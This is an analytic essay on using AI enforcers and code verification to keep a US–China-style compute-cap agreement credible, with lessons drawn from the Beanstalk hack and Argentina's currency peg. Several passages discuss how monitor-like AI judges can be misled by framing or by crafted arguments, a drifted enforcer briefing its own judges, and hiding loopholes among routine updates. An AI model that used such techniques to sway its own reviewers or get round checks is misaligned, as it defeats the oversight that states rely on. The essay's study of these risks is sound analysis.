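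Suppose A runs 90 units on chips that do ten times as much work as the old ones, and the enforcer asks nine fresh copies of itself whether this is a breach. Three read a briefing by A's engineers, three read one by B's, and three read the raw records. If all nine agree, the verdict probably doesn't depend on how the case was presented.

Code verification is unusually informative here because a fresh copy has no accumulated memories, so its verdict depends only on the approved program, the briefing and any random numbers it uses. If the enforcer publishes the briefing and the random numbers, B can rerun the case itself and check that it gets the same verdict.

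But identical copies share every flaw, so an argument that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others. A might submit a technical argument for counting its new chips at a tenth of their real power, containing an error that this model always overlooks. Each copy would then sincerely conclude that A is complying, even though nobody has corrupted it. Varying the briefings doesn't help if they all include A's argument, and A can reasonably insist that every judge hear its case.

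Agreement between copies is then weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose A is in the right in half of its cases, and in a fifth of the others it finds an argument that leads every copy to the wrong verdict. If the copies make no other mistakes, a unanimous verdict for A is correct only 83 per cent of the time, however many copies there are.

Resetting the copies makes it easier for A to find such an argument by practising on its own copy of the program. A human judge might remember being tricked, but a fresh copy won't know about the trick unless somebody includes it in the briefing.

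The institution could have several different models review each argument, which would catch flaws that only one of them has. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that it could use weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep the judges from seeing them. If it had to decide anyway, it would choose an option that was safe, though not the best. However, the filter has to distinguish bad arguments from good ones that are surprising. There may also be no option that is safe for both rivals. Ignoring A's chips could give A a permanent lead, while shutting them down could punish A for an honest improvement. An enforcer that refuses to consider new arguments about chips also works almost like a fixed rule.

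### The power of the briefing

Whoever briefs the copies has considerable influence over them, even without lying. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested how the framing of a question changes a model's answer when the facts stay the same. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct label is "courts", not "consumer", but a model said yes both when asked whether this was a courts question and when asked whether it was a consumer question.

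The nine models they tested could have good average accuracy and still answer almost no case correctly in every version. This standard is harsh because each case had at least 54 yes-or-no versions. If its errors were independent, a model that got 95 per cent of versions right would get all 54 right only about 6 per cent of the time. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found a similar problem with legal interpretation. Fifteen models judged whether each of 138 scenarios was covered, with the question phrased nine ways. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict for all nine phrasings.

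Both experiments used models much weaker than today's best, and some of the phrasings contained negations that the models may simply have misread. But better models won't necessarily be harder to mislead. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, gave models the relevant documents and questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another. They altered the documents, for example by changing the date on which a law took effect, so that the text implied a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed misleading. The models still tended to rely on false material that looked authoritative, and larger models did so more.

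In the compute-cap agreement, the long-running enforcer knows the most about the case, so it would be the natural choice to write the briefings. But if its goal has drifted, it would be briefing the copies that judge it. A and B could instead each write a briefing, a neutral body could write a third, and different copies could read the three in each of the six possible orders. Comparing their verdicts would show whether the order mattered, but not whether all three briefings left something out, such as a feature of the new chips that only A's engineers know about. Fresh copies could advise on what a fair briefing should contain, but they would first need a briefing themselves.

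### Simple mechanisms and flexible minds

Leskelä says that a party can make some commitments very transparent by giving them to a simple automatic device, separate from the party's own complicated reasoning, so that others can see what the device will do. But such a device can't respond sensibly to events its builders didn't expect, and it probably couldn't represent most interesting contracts. Leskelä concludes that these "dumber mechanisms" suit destructive threats better than complex trades. For example, it is easy to automate a rule like "cut the power above 100 units" but not one like "share future resources equally".

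A flexible mind could apply the second rule, but its decisions would be hard for others to predict. Leskelä notes that scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of a worm and, after years of work, still can't explain most of what its nervous system does. A large AI model has billions of parameters, and a reader can't tell what it will decide even if all of them are published. Even someone who partly understands how a system reaches its decisions may not be able to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation.

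Suppose a simple enforcer reads three numbers, each with 200 possible values. A computer can list the enforcer's order for each of the eight million combinations before the states sign. If the enforcer also reads a single 300-word letter, written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹²⁰⁰ possible letters. B can verify every bit of both programs, but B can know every order the program could give only for the simple one. In general, the more an enforcer adapts to what it learns, the less others can learn from a proof of its code about what it will do.

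Unpredictability also weakens deterrence. With the earlier penalty of 150 and gain of 80, a breach must raise A's chance of punishment by more than 53 percentage points to deter A. Suppose A expects a 90 per cent chance of punishment if it cheats at 140 units, but also a 40 per cent chance if it complies at 95 units, because a flexible enforcer might object to its new chips. Cheating then raises the chance of punishment by only 50 points, so A does better by cheating.

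Inspecting an AI enforcer's reasoning may get easier with time. Leskelä suggests that advanced AI systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent, because others would then trade with them more readily. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay heavily could develop AI whose reasoning it could largely inspect. A weaker party might still have trouble checking the result for itself.

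The states could also limit how much the flexible part can do. A model might decide how to count new chips, while a short program that both states have proved correct rejects any change of more than 10 per cent a year and any penalty above the deposit. B still wouldn't know what the model would decide, but it would know from the proof the largest change and penalty the model could order. But the limits would also stop the enforcer from responding fully if A's chips suddenly became ten times better.

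### Leaving decisions for later

Instead of asking the enforcer to reinterpret the agreement, the states could keep the power to change the enforcer so that it doesn't become outdated as the world changes. It would then be only as secure as its amendment procedure. B's check would also be more complicated, because B would have to compare the program with the latest approved version and confirm that the approval was genuine.

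O'Keefe surveys five legal tools that let parties bind themselves now to decisions that someone will make later, within limits set in advance. The simplest is an option. In O'Keefe's example, a buyer pays $100 so that a seller can't withdraw an offer of land at $5,000. Using an option, A and B could agree that either may lower the cap from 100 units to 50 after a review. But they would have to choose the 50 at signing, and it might turn out to be the wrong number.

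Courts sometimes release parties from a contract when circumstances have made it impossible or pointless, but not because of ordinary bad luck. In O'Keefe's example, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat to Iran at a flat rate, and then the closure of the Suez Canal lengthens the voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles. The shipowner still has to deliver at the agreed price. Under one economic theory of these cases, the loss falls on whichever party could better have prevented or insured against it. If chips turned out to be unexpectedly powerful, that party would usually be the state that designed them.

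The states could also write a standard, such as a duty to keep computing "at a level that gives neither side a decisive advantage". O'Keefe describes an American court that enforced a duty to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because the publishing industry had practices to compare against. Another court refused to enforce a promise to use "best efforts" to agree on renewing a contract, since nothing showed how much effort was enough. There are no customary practices for balancing superpowers' AI, so a standard would give the enforcer a lot of discretion.

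Renegotiation lets the parties use what they have learned, but parties required to negotiate may still fail to agree. If A has become stronger, B will probably get worse terms than it could have had at signing. O'Keefe suggests making the advantaged party pay heavily if the talks fail. In the compute-cap agreement, that would mean taking A's deposit if A refused a reasonable offer, and someone would have to decide what was reasonable.

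A third party could decide each year how many units a new chip counts for. It could resemble the dispute boards often used in large construction projects, which usually consist of three neutral experts. The parties choose them at the start so that they already know the project when a dispute arises. O'Keefe advises against naming an individual expert years ahead, because that person may have died or acquired a conflict of interest by the time they are needed. Private parties can ask a court to enforce an arbitrator's award, but A and B would rely on the enforcer to carry out the board's decisions. Anyone who gained control of the board could therefore direct the enforcer, even if it was working perfectly.

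### Reviews and expiry dates

Forethought suggests that the United States and China could limit their first deal to resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and commit to negotiating the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage if they misjudge the terms, and allows for changes in what each country values, especially if its leaders don't yet fully trust or understand the advice they get from AI. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. It provided for a review after 30 years, which arguably made the treaty possible, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be.

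A fixed term may lead both sides to race for a stronger bargaining position before it ends. Suppose the deal is worth 5 a year to each state, and a head start in the next negotiation is worth 20. With 15 years left, a state that breaks the deal gives up 75 to gain 20. With three years left, it gives up only 15 for the same gain. Each side can foresee this and may decide to break the deal before the other does, so the deal can collapse well before its final years.

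The Antarctic Treaty avoided this problem by having a review date but no expiry date. After 30 years, any of the main parties could call a conference, and the treaty would continue if none did. None has called one. A and B could copy this, or extend a 20-year deal every five years so that at least 15 years always remained. Either arrangement gives the state that benefits from the existing terms a reason to block changes.

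Forethought also discusses a clause that would void a deal if an agreed future AI model concluded that it was badly conceived. It raises the idea for private deals, where the clause could protect people from their own mistakes. Between A and B, the choice of model would be very important, because if A trained it, A might be able to cancel the agreement without modifying the enforcer.

### The Beanstalk takeover

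Beanstalk was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a token meant to hold its value against the dollar. People with a stake in Beanstalk could vote to change the program. An emergency function carried out a proposal after only 24 hours if about two-thirds of the votes supported it.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal disguised as a donation to Ukraine. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) explains that the attacker hid the proposal's real function behind a design that lets one program pass work to another. After the 24 hours had passed, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral, because the borrower receives and repays the money within a single transaction. Beanstalk gave newly acquired tokens voting power immediately, so the loan gave the attacker about 80 per cent of the votes, according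 to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025). The attacker then passed the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan in one transaction of more than 20 operations.

Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, estimate that the attack caused about $182 million in damage and made the attacker a profit of about $76 million. The attacker used the program's own amendment procedure to authorise the theft, and so did not need to break into the program.

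Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's auditor said the exploited code differed from the code it had reviewed, and that the developers disputed this. Comparing hashes could have settled the dispute before anyone lost money. But if the auditor had approved the exploited code, including its voting rule, the hashes would have matched and the attack would still have worked.

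Other organisations have had incidents like Beanstalk's. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 incidents at organisations that run on blockchains and found that 14 involved control of voting tokens and 9 exploited flaws in code or in connected systems. Audits concentrated almost entirely on code. In 2023 an attacker at one such organisation, Synthetify, submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone was paying attention. Nobody else voted, so the attacker hid a theft in a later proposal, which passed unopposed.

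A can't borrow a majority for a few seconds if every amendment needs signatures from both states. But it could send B's engineers dozens of harmless updates to the chip definitions and hide a loophole in the next one. If B signed that update, the loophole would become part of the approved version, so B's check the next morning would succeed. B's best protection is to have its engineers examine and rebuild every new version, however minor it seems, and to require a long delay before it takes effect.

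Delay is a problem when the enforcer has a dangerous fault, which is why Beanstalk had an emergency function. The states could let either side suspend penalties for a week but not change the program. A week is much less than the 60 days A needs to train a decisive model, but the states would have to limit how often A could suspend penalties.

Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that Beanstalk's developers temporarily shut off voting and paused the program after the theft. They later put changes under the control of a wallet that required several people's signatures. This closed the route the attacker had used, but users then had to trust the people who held the keys.

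## How much credibility verification adds

Beanstalk's users could check the code but ended up having to trust the key holders. Similarly, B can check the enforcer's program closely but has to estimate whatever else affects whether the commitments are kept. Its decision to sign depends on the program and those other factors together.

The enforcer makes A keep its commitment only if all six conditions hold, so the credibility of that commitment is roughly a product of six probabilities:

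credibility = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each is the probability that one condition holds given that all the earlier ones do, so B doesn't have to assume that the conditions are independent. For example, true meter readings may be a sign that A's officials respect the agreement, in which case the bank is also more likely to obey, and B can use a higher p₅.

The probabilities in this table are hypothetical.

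| Condition | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The approved program is running | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 2. It is right as written | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3. Its inputs are true | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4. It stays running and connected | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5. Its orders have enough effect | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6. Its rule still means what the parties meant | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **All six** | **0.43** | **0.62** |

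Verification adds 18 percentage points, which is a lot for one technology. But the other five probabilities multiply to 0.62, so even a perfect proof would add less than one more point. Raising p₆ from 0.85 to 0.95, perhaps by reviewing the definition of a unit more often, would add about seven. The benefit of verification also depends on the other five probabilities. If they multiplied to only 0.2, the same improvement in p₁ would add 6 points instead of 18.

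The product is slightly too low, because A might stay under the cap for its own reasons even when the enforcer has failed. If A did so in a fifth of those cases, the totals would rise to 0.55 and 0.69.

### When the gain decides whether to sign

Forethought's example measures satisfaction as the base-10 logarithm of resources. The gamble of having no deal is worth 2 to B, and an equal share of 5,000 units is worth about 3.7. If a failed deal is worth 0, B should sign once credibility exceeds 2/3.7, or about 0.54. The credibility of the deal in the table is below this threshold without verification and above it with verification. B would value the unverified deal the same as a guaranteed 41 units, the gamble the same as 100, and the verified deal the same as 189, which is still far below the 5,000 units B would get from a deal certain to hold.

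Whether both states would sign a deal also depends on their odds of winning without one. Forethought calculates that, assuming the deal will hold, an even split suits both states as long as each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning. If the deal's credibility is only 0.62, and each state expects to be left with 1 unit if it fails, the range shrinks to between 43 and 57 per cent. At a credibility of 0.43, no odds would make both states sign.

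States have a reason not to wait for perfect verification. Forethought shows that the total gain from a deal shrinks on average as the states learn who is ahead. At even odds, giving each state just enough to match its gamble takes 200 of the 10,000 units and leaves 9,800 to share. At odds of 90 to 10, about 6,000 are left, and at 99 to 1, fewer than 900. If A and B spent five years improving their attestation hardware, one of them might no longer want an even split by the time it was ready.

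The threshold also depends on how bad failure would be. Forethought notes that parties can accept more risk if they have a fairly robust way to recover what they staked. If B could always get back the 10 units it started with, its threshold would fall to 0.37 and it could sign without any verification. But if failure might mean permanent rule by a badly designed enforcer, which B valued at −10 in the earlier example, its threshold would rise to about 0.88, and proving the code unmodified could not raise credibility that far. With the table's figures, verification changes B's decision only when the threshold is between 0.43 and 0.62.

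### The cheapest way around the program

The table treats the six probabilities as fixed, as if failures happened by chance, but A chooses where to attack. Suppose it would cost A $5 million to forge an attestation, $40 million to bypass the meters unnoticed and $90 million to win over the bank. A will forge the attestation. If B's engineers raise the cost of forgery to $40 million, cheating becomes eight times as expensive. Raising it further, even to $4 billion, doesn't make cheating any more expensive, because A can bypass the meters for $40 million instead.

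Better verification can therefore lower one of the other probabilities. If A can no longer tamper with the program, it will put more effort into tampering with the meters, and p₃ might fall from 0.90 to 0.75. The verified total would then drop from 0.62 to 0.51, below B's threshold of 0.54.

Apart from its effect on costs, closing the cheapest route can still help B if it forces A to use methods that more people can notice. A technician could forge an attestation in a locked room, but bypassing the meters at a large data centre would require heavy cables and a crew to lay them. If A leaned on a foreign bank, the bank's staff would know.

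### Risk that accumulates

An agreement meant to last needs more than credibility at signing. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that something breaks the agreement for good. The chance that it survives 50 years is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, and for a century it is 13 per cent. An agreement that started at the table's 0.62 would fall below 0.54 within seven years.

Verification removes only part of this risk. If tampering with the software accounts for half a percentage point of the 2 per cent yearly risk, eliminating it raises the chance of surviving 50 years from 36 to 47 per cent. The yearly risk from all causes would have to be about 0.1 per cent for a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century.

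These figures assume that B knows the yearly risk. If B thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 4 per cent, the average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of surviving 50 years rises to 56 per cent. An agreement that lasted that long would probably be one with zero risk, so B could reasonably trust it more as time passed.

Leskelä argues that if the stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. Ten years of matching hashes and honest meter readings are therefore weak evidence of how A will behave in the year when it could gain a permanent lead.

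### Central banks on paper and in practice

Nobody has run an AI enforcer for states, so the closest evidence comes from human institutions with public written rules, such as central banks. Governments generally want stable prices in the long run but are often tempted to have the central bank print money for them. Many have tried to commit to stable prices by passing laws that make the bank independent.

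Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, compared central bank laws with what happened in practice. They scored the laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on a scale of 0 to 1, using 16 features such as the governor's term of office and the limits on lending to the government. They also counted how often governors changed and asked specialists how 23 of the banks worked in practice.

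Rich and poor countries' laws scored about the same, with medians of 0.33 and 0.34. Among industrial countries, those with stronger laws had lower inflation. Among developing countries, the law made no measurable difference, but inflation was higher where governors changed often. Argentina's law scored 0.40, above both medians, and gave the governor a four-year term. But by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed, and the average governor lasted about a year.

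Cukierman and colleagues argue that the law is a poor guide because it cannot specify who decides in every situation, which leaves gaps for tradition or power politics to fill, and because officials may depart from even a clear law. They also warn against reading too much into a governor's long tenure, since the government may never have a reason to replace a subservient governor. An unmodified program is similarly ambiguous, because A has no need to modify an enforcer it has already found a way around.

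Evidence from the industrial countries gives some support to simple, checkable rules. Nearly all of the law's association with low inflation there came from the limits on lending to the government. The bank's stated objectives and the rules for appointing governors added nothing significant.

This pattern is roughly what the product would predict, since a better rule helps most where people usually obey rules. But when Cukierman and colleagues tested whether, among developing countries, the law mattered more where governors changed less often, they found no significant effect. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because high inflation in one decade predicted more changes of governor in the next, and more changes of governor predicted higher inflation in the next.

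Later studies reached different results on both measures. Garriga and Rodriguez, in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) found that the turnover of governors was often not significant after controlling for other influences, and that its effect depended on including countries with very high inflation. The 1992 result is therefore too weak to show that laws don't matter in poorer countries.

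A newer study, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026), is more relevant to credibility because it covers what outsiders expect. It examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024. The researchers classed a change as politically motivated if, for example, the government had forced out the old governor or picked an ally as the new one. In doubtful cases, all three read the news coverage and judged the motive. In economies where most changes were political, forecasters expected long-term inflation to be about one percentage point above the official target. Where nearly all changes were political, they expected it to be more than two points above. The central bank's legal independence showed no such relationship with expectations.

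Bolhuis and colleagues also found that when a political change brought in a governor with unorthodox views, long-term expectations rose by a percentage point more than in comparable countries over two years, but they didn't move when the successor was orthodox. The forecasters seem to have judged the commitment mainly by who would carry it out.

### Argentina's convertibility law

In April 1991, after hyperinflation, Argentina made a much stricter commitment. A new law fixed the currency to the dollar, at what became one peso to one dollar, and required the central bank to back the pesos it issued with dollar reserves, up to a third of which could be Argentine government bonds in dollars. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), monthly inflation fell from 27 per cent in February 1991 to 2.8 per cent in May, and annual inflation fell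 to single digits by mid-1993.

Anyone could read this rule, and the central bank kept to it for years, but investors never fully believed it would last. De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler (2003) note in *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* that a gap between peso and dollar interest rates persisted throughout the 1990s, partly because lenders wanted compensation for the risk of a devaluation.

By 2001 the economy was in its third year of recession, and the government, struggling to borrow, began to work around its own rule. It taxed imports and subsidised exports, which acted as a devaluation for trade but left the official exchange rate unchanged. It pushed out the central bank's president, whom investors regarded as a strict guardian of the currency. In April it amended the bank's charter to let the bank lend without limit against government debt. De la Torre and colleagues say this effectively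 removed the rule on backing pesos, although the bank's holdings of government debt never exceeded the old limit that year. Governments short of cash further weakened the system by issuing quasi-monies without dollars behind them.

The official one-to-one rate lasted until January 2002, a month after the government restricted withdrawals from bank accounts. By the end of that year a dollar cost 3.4 pesos. The economy shrank by 11 per cent in 2002, and unemployment passed 20 per cent.

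Argentina had tried to make its promise credible by making it very costly to break. The government avoided discouraging dollar borrowing, because doing so might have suggested that it expected a devaluation. Many firms therefore earned pesos but owed dollars, and a devaluation would ruin them. Dominguez and Tesar (2005), in *International Borrowing and Macroeconomic Performance in Argentina*, describe a vicious circle in which the government felt compelled to keep raising the cost of leaving the system to maintain its credibility. When Argentina had to leave, those costs made the crisis worse.

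The same trade-off applies to an enforcer with a harsher penalty. Suppose the harsher penalty raises the deal's credibility from 0.62 to 0.75 but lowers the value to B of a failed deal from 0 to −2, perhaps because A might turn the enforcer's weapons on B. The deal is worth about 2.3 to B either way, so B gains nothing from the extra credibility.

The comparison with AI enforcers has limits. Argentina was making a commitment to its own citizens and investors, and its government could lawfully change the rule alone, whereas A could not do this to a jointly built enforcer. Argentina also amended the charter openly, and a daily comparison with the approved text would have caught the change. The government was not looking for a chance to cheat, since it spent 2001 trying desperately to save the system. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office attributes the collapse mainly to government spending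 that was inconsistent with a fixed exchange rate, made worse by outside shocks such as Brazil's devaluation in 1999. An enforcer would not have given in to political pressure as officials did, but it still could not have paid out dollars that the country didn't have.

### Where verification is worth most

Verification adds most when the other five probabilities are already high. Suppose A and B agree to swap two digital tokens tomorrow. The program holds both tokens, checks that each state has signed, and transfers them. It needs no meters or inspectors, the penalty is not receiving the other token, and the definition of a token will not change overnight. If the other five probabilities are 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, their product is 0.92. Raising p₁ from 0.70 to 0.99 then raises credibility from 0.65 to 0.91. A small risk remains that the people who run the ledger will override the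 program, as happened after the thefts from The DAO and Cetus.

Verification is also very useful when the commitment is about what the program itself does. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, a user wants to know whether an answer went through a particular safety filter, and the measured program controls that step. In their tests, however, the program called the filter's model on an outside service, which the user also had to trust. A and B could similarly agree on a program that examines A's secret records and tells B only whether they comply with a rule. A proof of the code almost directly addresses A's main worry, which is that the program might reveal more than that. It helps B much less, because the records might still be incomplete.

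A 50-year cap on computing is close to the opposite case. The facts lie outside the program, the penalty depends on other people's help, and the meaning of the rule is likely to change. The states would get more from verification if they used it for shorter promises within the larger agreement. For example, the enforcer could hold a quarter's deposit in digital tokens and release it once both states signed the quarterly inspection report. Each promise would be modest, but B would lose only a few months' progress if one failed.

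### Promises and threats

Leskelä argues that AI systems will probably find it much easier to make cooperative promises credible than threats, because the other side has to do work to verify a commitment. If A offers to share resources, B has good reason to examine A's code. But if A threatens to wreck B's data centres unless B pays, B may choose not to examine it, since A gains little from a threat that B doesn't believe. Leskelä compares A to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract committing the kidnapper to kill his hostages.

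This asymmetry is welcome but incomplete. B can't make a real device harmless by refusing to inspect it. Leskelä acknowledges that A could bind itself to a threat whether or not B was listening, though this would be unwise. Simple automatic devices are another exception, because short programs are the easiest to verify. Better verification may therefore make crude threats more credible along with promises. Leskelä hopes that the builders of a shared system for checking commitments would bar its use for extortion, a ban that would benefit most of its users.

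The enforcer's penalty is a threat against A, but A has agreed to it because B wouldn't sign otherwise. A therefore has a reason to help B verify the penalty when they sign. That reason disappears if A later decides to cheat, so while A still wants the agreement, B should get the right to repeat the checks later.

### Misplaced trust

A valid proof can also do harm if people take it as evidence of more than it shows. Jin and colleagues call this a "misalignment of trust". They expect most casual users of AI agents to rely on the community's opinion of a filter rather than judge its quality themselves. They propose that users demand proofs only for filters that researchers have tested and recommended. Similarly, states could publish, with every matching hash, the date and result of the latest checks on the meters, the deposit and the power switch.

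Experts can make this mistake too. The IMF was initially sceptical of Argentina's convertibility law, but grew much more confident after the system survived the Mexican financial crisis of 1995. In October 1998, when the economy was already turning down, the head of the IMF called Argentina's recent experience "exemplary", although some of his staff later told the evaluators they had thought the praise unwarranted. Between January and September 2001 the IMF raised its total commitments to Argentina to about $22 billion. The fixed exchange rate was a visible success, but the evaluators concluded that the gains of the 1990s had masked growing weaknesses, above all in public finances, which the exchange rate rule didn't control.

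In the compute-cap agreement, misplaced trust could lower credibility by more than verification had raised it. Suppose B is so impressed by the daily proof that it cuts the number of inspectors, and p₃, the probability that the enforcer's inputs are true, falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Credibility then falls from 0.62 to 0.41, below the 0.43 it was before B verified anything. B would also be less likely to notice the drop, because the hash would still match every morning.
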